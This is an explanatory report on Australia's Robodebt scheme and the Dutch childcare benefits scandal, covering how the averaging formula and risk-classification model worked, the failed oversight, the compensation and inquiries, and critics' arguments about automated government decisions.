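# Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as warnings about automated government

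## How Australia's Robodebt scheme worked and what the Royal Commission found

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded welfare money back from hundreds of thousands of people under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which calculated debts with a formula that had no legal basis. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Both cases are often cited in arguments about artificial intelligence in government because a computer system helped determine who owed the state money, and the state carried on for years after complaints began. Critics take them as evidence that automated decisions escape accountability. Others argue that law, politics and officials were at fault and that the software mattered much less.

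Automated decision-making uses a computer system to make, or largely determine, an official decision about a person. The system may be a rule-based program, which applies steps that people wrote, such as a formula, and doesn't learn from data. It may also be a learned model, which uses machine learning to derive its scoring rules from past cases. Robodebt was a rule-based program simple enough that anyone could have done its sums with a calculator, while the Dutch authority used a learned model.

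### From a tax record to a debt notice

Australia works out most income support fortnight by fortnight. Recipients declare what they earned in each fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise, so that a person who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight gets help in that fortnight. Employers, however, reported pay to the tax office as a total for the year, or for some stretch of it. Robodebt forced the yearly figure into the fortnightly test. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the process in an overview that the blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reprints. It ran roughly as follows:

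1. The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits through an agency called Centrelink, obtained each recipient's yearly earnings from the tax office and matched them to its own records.
2. Where the two sets of figures disagreed, the system flagged a discrepancy.
3. The department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain the difference.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not account for the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system applied income averaging. In its plainest form this means dividing a person's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, whatever the person earned in each. (If the employer had given a shorter period, the system averaged over that.)
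5. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment, and the department issued a debt notice, often with a 10 per cent penalty on top.
6. The department then deducted the money from current benefits or demanded repayments. If a former recipient did not respond, it engaged private debt collectors, and it could seize a tax refund.

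Confirming the employer's figure could leave people with a false debt. People who logged on often saw the right employer and the right annual total, and confirmed them. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread that total over fortnights in which they had not worked.

In a simplified example of averaging, a student earns A$26,000 over 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16, when she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. She had no income while claiming, so she was paid the right amount and owes nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight. That income would have reduced her benefit by (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight, so the system calculates a debt of A$425 × 16 = A$6,800, out of the A$8,000 she received that year. A 10 per cent penalty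 raises the debt to A$7,480.

Although the yearly total and the arithmetic in this example are correct, averaging causes an error by moving earnings from fortnights when she claimed nothing, where they affected no benefit, into fortnights when she did claim. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody on the same wage all year, and the Royal Commission accepted that it was legitimate where other evidence showed a regular income. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement. But most recipients had irregular earnings, and Human Services had reason to know that averaging would produce wrong debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services compared the two methods in 2014 and found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by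 hand.

### By hand first, then by software

Human Services had matched tax data to benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, and an officer reviewed each one, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The Robodebt plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The department could not investigate that many one at a time, so it stopped investigating and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some needed payslips from five years back, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

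Staff first applied averaging by hand, in pilots in 2015 and then in a manual program from July 2015 to mid-2016. They worked on the same principle that the tax figure stood unless the recipient disproved it. The unlawful step therefore came before the automation. The department also had a clear warning, because about 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in the pilots never responded, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it.

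The online system, called the Online Compliance Intervention, went live in July 2016 with around 1,000 recipients and opened fully in September. The department then sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files it had previously investigated in a year. These letters asked for an explanation and did not always lead to a debt, but by the department's count about 80 per cent of those sent between July and December 2016 did. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts using averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of everyone who had been through the online system.

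Many recipients never saw the first letter. The department wrote to whatever address it had on file, even for people who had left the benefit system years earlier, and treated the lack of a reply as grounds for averaging their income. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The online system sometimes deleted earnings they had already declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name was recorded in two different ways. The debt notices did not explain how the debts had been calculated.

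After heavy press coverage over the summer of 2016–17, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had staff carry out a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. The scheme continued under a new name, then under another from October 2018. Averaging was still used in between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the last three financial years. The manual step did not fix the debts, because the formula behind them stayed the same.

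The Royal Commission found that the scheme's initial automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Averaging made the debts wrong, and automating it let the department issue them far faster than its staff could have caught the mistakes.

### The checks that failed

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law, and its lawyers raised a concern before the scheme began. In late 2014 they advised that calculating a debt by "smoothing", or averaging, a year's income might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. On 20 February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a brief from officials on the plan, which noted that the law would have to change. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required. The version that cabinet's budget committee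 approved on 25 March omitted averaging and included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed in between so that it no longer needed new law. The number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the projected savings had barely moved, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Commission also pointed out that seeking new law, the honest course, would have been awkward, because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received their benefits years earlier.

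Some staff objected too. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns with her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had written.

Independent review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal reached the right answer early. Recipients could appeal to the tribunal, and in several cases its members set averaged debts aside. On 8 March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate from actual salary records, which it had the legal power to demand. A department lawyer looked for an error of law in the ruling and found none. Human Services did not appeal. It complied in the cases it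 lost but kept averaging other recipients' income, and it did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders knew about them. In 2018 Social Services dropped its only appeal after a lawyer noted that the case would bring the question of legality into the open.

Individual appeals were poorly suited to correcting an error that the department was repeating across hundreds of thousands of files. A successful appeal gave relief to the person who brought it but left the rule in place.

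The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the rule itself and began doing so in January 2017. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", which cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission found that the opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. When the Ombudsman asked for the department's legal advice, officials at first withheld the 2014 document. They handed it over on 1 March and said that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. This was false because the chance to correct the tax data had been part of the plan from the beginning.

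In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's business rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited this finding for the next two years against journalists, charities, academics and a Senate committee. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, but took it out after Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, assured him that the legal position was "not uncertain". Two weeks later government lawyers sent Leon a draft opinion suggesting the scheme was unlawful, and she did not correct what she had told him.

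Social Services had another chance to act in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz gave it a draft opinion that the legislation did not permit averaging. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised.

### The Amato orders, the refunds and the deaths

Two recipients challenged averaging in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019. Rather than defend averaging before a judge, Human Services recalculated her debt to nil from other evidence, hoping this would end the case. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The opinion did not reach the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October. On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the government would stop raising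 debts on averaged data alone, and later that month it agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. The court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the government had conceded, the court never heard a full argument in defence of averaging.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and it closed the scheme at the end of June. In its announcement, the government cited 470,000 debts, but one person could have more than one. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower.

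The government settled the *Prygodicz* class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The settlement included A$112 million in new money. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* makes clear that most of the usual headline figure of A$1.8 billion was debt the government had already agreed to cancel or refund.

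The scheme also failed as a savings measure. The government had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion by 2021–22. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running the scheme and winding it up at about A$971 million. The net loss was about A$565 million.

People often overstate what the Royal Commission found about suicides. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had debts under the scheme and had died by suicide. It knew of a third death that "appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter" sent in 2017. It was confident that there were others but gave no total, because the agency could supply none, and it accepted that such a number would be hard to gather reliably. It also found that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, and that he did not order a comprehensive review.

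### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations, two of them on automated decision-making. It criticised ministers, finding that Morrison had failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed cabinet to be misled, and that Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals to other bodies for possible further action.

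The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, finished its inquiries in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two of them, Campbell and Leon.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) received six referrals and at first declined to investigate any of them. In 2024 it argued that the Royal Commission had already fully explored the conduct and that the NACC itself had no power to impose sanctions, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge brought in to reconsider the matter, decided that all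 six referrals warranted investigation.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found that the other four, Morrison, Campbell and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators made these findings on the balance of probabilities. They referred nobody to prosecutors because the key admissions by Withnell and Wilson were not admissible in a criminal court, which left too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

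These outcomes partly conflict with those of the Royal Commission, which found that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and rejected part of Morrison's evidence as untrue. The anti-corruption body attributed Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the investigation had also vindicated his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The outcomes differ partly because the later inquiry looked only at particular events and asked whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption, and partly because the two inquiries disagreed about what Morrison and Campbell did.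 Neither inquiry doubted that the scheme was unlawful.

Evidence from the Royal Commission led the class action's lawyers to challenge the 2021 settlement, and the court set it aside. The amended claims included misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official harms someone by acting unlawfully, either knowingly or with reckless indifference. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement, so the misfeasance claim never went to trial. The new settlement is worth A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million and includes up to A$13.5 million in legal costs, as The New Daily (2026) reported. The newspaper put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

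## How the Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened

Robodebt's averaging formula created debts that many people did not owe. The Dutch tax authority often reclaimed a family's benefit for the whole year because of a real but sometimes very small gap in its paperwork. A machine-learning model helped choose which families to check, but officials decided what each family had to repay.

### How a small gap became a large debt

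Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. During the scandal it covered about a third of the cost for high earners and up to 96 per cent for the poorest families, and parents had to pay the rest. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and calculated the final amount later. If that amount was lower, families owed the difference, often after they had spent the money on childcare.

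Parliament passed the 2005 law on paying and recovering benefits without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions when the rules led to an unreasonable result. The authority read the law as requiring all-or-nothing recovery, so it reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit over a small shortfall or missing document. The junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, confirmed in a letter to parliament that staff worked this way until October 2019 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff could treat the entire claim as unjustified if parents had failed to pay a small part of their contribution.

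Suppose a family's childcare costs €13,000 in a year. The parents receive €12,000 in benefit and must pay the other €1,000 themselves, but they can prove only €800 of that. This leaves €200, or about 1.5 per cent of the cost, unaccounted for. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit by the same percentage and reclaim about €185 (€12,000 × 200 ÷ 13,000), but the authority would have reclaimed all €12,000.

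The rule hit poor families hardest because they received the largest benefits. A missing signature on a childcare contract could have the same effect as an unpaid contribution, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

The authority could then treat the size of the debt as evidence against the parents. Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on their means, but the authority refused one to anyone it had labelled as acting with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Amnesty reported that staff gave this label by default to parents who had been marked as fraudsters and owed more than €3,000. In the example above, a €200 gap produces a debt four times the €3,000 threshold. Van Huffelen acknowledged that staff often applied the label with too little justification, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount. Some families with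 the label fell below the subsistence minimum, and in some cases the authority refused to take part in settling their debts.

### Investigations of whole childcare agencies

Some childminding agencies committed fraud by claiming benefit on behalf of parents without charging the compulsory contribution. One, De Appelbloesem, never told its clients that they had to pay it. Investigators raided the agency in 2009 and a court sent its director to prison, but the tax authority still reclaimed the benefit from the parents. In November 2010 the House of Representatives asked the government to pursue fraudulent agencies instead of parents who had acted in good faith. The minister of social affairs, Henk Kamp, replied that the law did not allow this.

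Political pressure grew in 2013, when the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that Bulgarians had registered briefly at Dutch addresses, claimed housing and healthcare benefits, and left. Between 2007 and 2013 more than 800 people had received about €4 million in this way. None of that money was childcare benefit, but parliament demanded stricter checks. The tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue organisations it suspected of enabling fraud.

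In many cases the team worked on an "80-20" presumption that 80 per cent of a suspect agency's clients were fraudulent and 20 per cent were innocent. The authority had no figures to support this. Its best-known target was Dadim, an agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and officials who visited 16 of its childminders in November 2013 found no evidence of it either. In April 2014 the authority nevertheless classified 317 of Dadim's clients, almost all of them dual nationals, as fraudsters.

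Staff searched databases to identify an agency's clients. Van Huffelen told parliament that they did not use the risk-classification model for these investigations. Four months later, an official analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, found that staff had added the model's scores to the files of a screening team that assessed reports of misuse and helped start the agency investigations. The scores may therefore have influenced some investigations, but the analysis did not establish how often.

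### How the risk-classification model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority ran the model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones by how likely they were to contain errors.

Analysts first trained the model on cases that staff had already checked and corrected, taken from the forerunner of the FSV fraud register. They regularly added the results of new manual reviews as further examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model calculated which characteristics and cut-off values best separated the two groups. It relied on correlations, and nobody established beforehand whether these had a causal explanation.

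Training the model this way could reinforce existing suspicions. The authority put about half the people in FSV on a watch list, staff reviewed every application or change those people submitted, and the results became training examples too. The examples of "incorrect" applications probably also mixed trivial mistakes with serious ones, since officials could reject a whole claim over a small gap. The official analysis recommended that future models use random samples or control groups, which would have shown how common errors were among people nobody suspected.

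The official list of the model's inputs, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag*, includes the distance from home to the childcare provider, the number of times a parent had moved house, outstanding debts to the authority, and the number of people registered at the address. The model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality and how long ago the authorities had activated the applicant's citizen service number. According to a document on the model's privacy risks, this last indicator was meant to show how long somebody had been in the country.

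The model assessed these indicators in combination. For example, it linked the number of residents at an address to the number of children, because two residents could be a single parent and a child, as is ordinary for a childcare claim, or two adults without children, which would be unusual. The model's weights changed as analysts added new examples, so officials could not later work out how much any single indicator had contributed to a person's score.

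Each month the authority passed the highest-scoring applications to staff, up to the number they could handle. It left out unchanged claims, recently checked ones and those already under objection. Amnesty reported that selection immediately suspended a family's payments. But *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, reported that new applicants had to wait for their money, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the review was over.

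Reviewers asked for documents and checked them against the legal conditions. They always made the decision, which is the human override that many critics of automation ask for. But Amnesty, citing the Dutch data protection authority's findings, noted that the system did not show them why an application had scored highly. A reviewer could clear a family but could not judge whether the model had selected it on sensible grounds.

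The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims for review, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. That rate does not measure the model's accuracy because, as in Robodebt, people could lose money for not replying even if they had done nothing wrong. In the agency study's sample of 600 of these claims, staff had written to 448 applicants for information, and 221 had not replied fully. The law required staff to send a reminder before stopping the benefit, but they sent one in only 71 of those 221 cases. In some processes, they stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder.

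### How many victims came by each route

The official studies of the model do not break down all recognised victims by how they came under suspicion. By one estimate, the agency investigations harmed about 2,200 families. The model selected just over 80,000 people across childcare and rent benefits, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the childcare scandal. The model may not have caused all of their losses, because officials may have harmed some of them after a different check.

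The two figures add up to far fewer than the tens of thousands of parents the government has compensated. The authority also selected claims in other ways, including one called "high benefit, high risk", which picked out claims above a certain amount.

The agency study compared that simple check with the model, using 600 childcare claims selected by each. The researchers had chosen 100 claims in each set because the parents were recognised victims. Of the other 500 in each set, 146 of the model's selections and 145 of the simple check's involved recognised victims. The researchers picked the samples to cover particular outcomes, such as stopped or reduced benefits, so the results are not rates for all parents. The figures do suggest that once an official had opened a file, it made little difference whether the model or the simple check had selected it. The study also found no sign that officials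 reviewed the model's selections more harshly, apart from marking more of those applicants for future manual checks. It did not examine whether the model had selected people fairly.

### The racial profiling charge

The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had not needed it, because less intrusive methods were available. The regulator also found that, after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, staff looking for organised fraud investigated all 6,047 benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data, and a separate €3.7 million in April 2022 over the FSV fraud blacklist.

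In its 2021 report, Amnesty went further and accused the authority of racial profiling. It argued that scoring non-citizens as riskier treated them as more prone to wrongdoing because of a shared characteristic, and that nationality is closely tied to ethnicity. The government replied that taking Dutch citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. That reply is weak because the model could score Ghanaians and Bulgarians differently from Dutch citizens without distinguishing between the two groups.

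The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gave the charge some statistical support by comparing the childcare applicants whom the model had selected with all recipients of the benefit:

| | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

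People without Dutch nationality were about five times as common among those selected as among all recipients. The selected parents were also much poorer and far more often single, so this comparison cannot establish how much of the difference came from the nationality indicator. According to the analysis, part of the explanation is that people on low incomes receive larger benefits and so risk larger repayments. Removing the nationality indicator would not have solved the problem, because the age of a person's citizen service number also identified recent arrivals.

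According to an account from the University of Antwerp, the regulator compared two fictitious applicants who were identical except for citizenship and found that the non-Dutch one scored as riskier. The account may not be fully reliable, because it also says that no official reviewed the parents the model flagged, which Van Huffelen's letter contradicts.

There is strong evidence that the model treated people differently by nationality. The evidence that it did so by ethnicity is weaker, because it counted dual nationals as Dutch. Staff also singled people out by background without using the model, as the Ghanaian search shows. A parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 criticised the model for using statistically irrelevant indicators and not correcting for bias. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

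### The warnings and the courts

Dutch parents had less help from independent review than Australians did. A tribunal in Australia identified the error early, but the department carried on. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, sided with the tax authority for years. Parents who had used De Appelbloesem challenged the demands in several court cases and lost. The Council held that the law required them to repay the benefit.

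An employee who handled parents' objections at the authority between 2014 and 2016 told a supervisor several times that it was treating parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned in writing that the authority had acted improperly towards parents, basing her view on a Council of State decision. The authority did not change its approach, and the public learned of Palmen's warning only in October 2020.

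On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the treatment of 232 families who had used Dadim. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman's report of the same year, it sharply criticised the authority, and it recommended compensation. But the Ombudsman could not force the authority to pay, and the affair drew little public attention until RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in September 2018.

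The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019, holding that the authority could weigh whether a repayment was proportionate in each case. Parliament had not added a hardship clause in the meantime, so the change came from the court's reading of the law. The authority stopped its strict approach around the same time.

The government appointed an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister. In March 2020 the committee recommended extending a compensation scheme for about 300 victims to other parents whom the tax authority had treated with "institutional bias". Critics thought the committee was too lenient toward the Council of State, which Donner had led as vice-president during part of the scandal.

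### The cabinet's fall and the cost of redress

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Its report of 17 December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, before an election scheduled for March. Prosecutors decided in January not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party won the election, and he formed a new cabinet in January 2022.

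The government promised in December 2020 that every wronged parent would receive at least €30,000. By June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward. The government's progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), shows that officials have since finished nearly all the individual assessments. Many families, however, are still waiting for compensation for further losses. Palmen, whose warning the authority ignored in 2017, now runs the redress programme as state secretary and hopes to complete it by the end of 2027. Its budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

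That deadline looks doubtful. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that a foundation that settles many of the remaining claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675.

The number of genuine victims is also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each had received at least €30,000, which would total at least €600 million. According to the summary in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and help for real victims had slowed as a result. The ministry did not expressly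 deny the findings but said that nobody could establish a number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

The state may also owe more to victims' children. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

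## The critics' case that the scandals are a warning against AI in government

Critics of automated government treat the two scandals as the same kind of failure, even though Robodebt ran on a formula and the Dutch authority used a learned model. A definition by Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, explains why. In *Robodebt*, an essay on the Australian scheme, he defines automation as "the use of data to create digital defaults for decisions", whether or not the software involves AI. A default stands unless somebody overturns it, and the critics' main complaint is that defaults become hard to overturn.

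Yee-Fui Ng's *Robogovt* (2025), a summary of her book on automated government, focuses on how hard it is to challenge an automated decision in law. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), warn against automating decisions that call for judgement. None of these writers sets the case out as a list, but combined with what campaigners say, it comes to five claims, and the two scandals support some of them much better than others.

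### Five claims about automated decisions

Automation repeats one mistake across a whole population. An officer who misjudges a file harms one person, and a colleague may well handle the next file differently. Robodebt's faulty formula affected hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it. Ng puts the number at over 600,000, while the Federal Court's figure is 433,000. Ng compares Robodebt with MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud after laying off agency staff. MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct. By Ng's account, it had a 93 per cent error rate and wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people as suspected fraudsters between 2013 and 2015. The point about scale is the critics' best-supported claim, and the Royal Commission reached much the same view of Robodebt.

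Automation also tends to move the burden of proof onto the citizen. Robodebt made recipients find old payslips to disprove a debt, whereas officers had once got the records from employers. Moynihan studies administrative burdens, the time, effort and distress involved in dealing with the state, and the essay describes another on the scheme's website. Recipients found a long page in legal language with a "Next" button at the bottom. The text above the button explained that clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay, but many people clicked without reading that far.

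Moynihan attributes this to a "clawback logic", in which recovering money becomes the purpose of a system and crowds out other values, such as fairness. Officials can apply that logic without a computer, as the Dutch did when they stopped families' benefits over unanswered letters. But automation made it much cheaper to apply in Australia, where the department could not have pursued so many people if it had had to gather the evidence itself.

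A third complaint is that people cannot contest a result when they cannot see how the state reached it. The Dutch model is the clearest example, since even the officials reviewing a claim did not know why it had scored highly. Ng describes three ways to challenge such a system in court:

- **The inputs.** A claimant can argue that biased data or code led to discrimination. These claims have rarely worked, because the legal tests turn on intention, causation and impact, which are hard to prove about an AI system.
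- **The output.** A claimant can argue that the result was irrational or, in the United States, that it denied due process. Challenges of this kind have succeeded in all three countries Ng compares, and the *Amato* case was one.
- **The use of personal data.** Of the three countries, only Britain has seen a successful challenge on this ground.

In *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, a review of Ng's book, the law professor Anna Huggins (2025) concludes that Australians harmed by automated decisions have comparatively weak legal protection. The Dutch experience fits Ng's account fairly well. The data protection authority found that the model discriminated, while parents who went to court lost for years. But they lost because of how judges read the benefits law, which a more transparent model would not have changed.

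Critics also say that officials defer to computer output. The two scandals offer thin evidence of this. Dutch reviewers cut or stopped the benefit in most of the cases the model sent them, which looks like deference, but they treated claims picked by a much cruder check about the same way. The British Post Office scandal is a better example. Ng recounts how 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 2000 and 2014 over shortfalls that existed only in the Horizon accounting software. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, cites a Post Office investigator who told the public inquiry that he wasn't "technically minded" enough to question the system.

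Critics' last claim is that responsibility is spread so widely that nobody answers for the harm. One Australian department ran Robodebt while another was responsible for the law it broke, and each could point to the other's assurances. No one has been prosecuted. Writing for a campaigning news site, Claudia Weisenberger (2026) goes further in *Robodebt encore?* and asserts that the scheme's architects faced no consequences. That is wrong, because official inquiries had by then found misconduct or corruption by several officials.

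Ng's own account is also hard to reconcile with this claim. She attributes the disasters to "deliberate choices" by politicians and public servants, which an inquiry can trace to the people who made them, as the Royal Commission did. The record better supports a narrower complaint, that officials answered for the scheme only years after it had done its damage. Moynihan suggests this delay arose partly because managers judged Robodebt by the money it would save and ignored or discouraged the caseworkers, recipients and advocates who could see it going wrong. Replacing staff with software makes this more likely because it leaves fewer people inside the agency to object.

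### Where these critics stop short

None of these critics opposes automation as such. Moynihan approves of American states that use data they already hold to renew Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without requiring forms. The essay's rule is that an automated default should not be punitive. If a system proposes to take something away from someone, a person should review the decision, and there should be a clear way to appeal. The rule makes sense because a mistaken renewal does much less harm to the state than a mistaken debt does to a family.

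Ng wants controls at three levels: courts and legal rights, scrutiny by outside bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, and better management within agencies. As Huggins notes, Ng accepts that nothing in the Robodebt judgments would stop Australia from automating welfare decisions with an accurate method.

Santow and Sacher accept automation where there is one right answer, as in a calculator's work. They object to automating discretionary decisions, in which an official has to weigh a person's circumstances. Robodebt fits this distinction poorly because averaging is the sort of sum a calculator does well, so a ban on automating discretion would not obviously have stopped the scheme. The Dutch case is closer to their concern, since families lost a whole year's benefit when officials believed they had no discretion to ask for less.

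The critics use the scandals as evidence about benefits, debts and public services. Their articles don't extend the argument to AI ministers, policy written by AI or a gradual loss of human control over the state. The two cases would be weak evidence for those fears, because ministers and senior officials in both countries wanted the money back and the systems helped them pursue it.

### The disability insurance law

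Santow and Sacher were writing about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities. In June 2026 parliament was debating a government bill to control the scheme's cost. Most of the debate was about cuts to services, but the bill also allowed a computer system to make decisions about support, expressly including those that involve discretion or "evaluative" judgement. For example, a system could decide what support a person needed and whether they could get NDIS funding.

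Santow and Sacher had two further objections. The bill narrowed the range of personal circumstances that could count in a decision, which makes a decision easier to automate and more likely to miss something important. It also removed routine internal review of automated decisions, in which a more senior officer looks at the decision again. Instead, the head of the agency could step in when they saw fit. Santow and Sacher noted that where immigration law has replaced internal review with a similar power, officials use it only in highly exceptional cases. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance should contain.

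The government spoke of automating "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. Santow and Sacher would have been less concerned about a bill limited to those claims. They argued that this bill had no such limit, so people with disabilities would have to rely on the restraint of whichever minister or agency head was in charge.

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). Weisenberger reported that the version that passed included the automation power and removed the right of appeal. Her second claim goes further than Santow and Sacher's account, which described the loss of a review inside the agency, a separate protection from an appeal to an outside tribunal.

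The NDIS changes most resemble Robodebt in the pressure to save money. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the government expected its changes to the NDIS to save A$37.8 billion over four years. That is nearly eight times what the government had once budgeted to save through Robodebt. The forecast covers the cuts as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how far the agency will rely on automation. Some parts of the law took effect at once, and the agency is introducing others over time.

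### The aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

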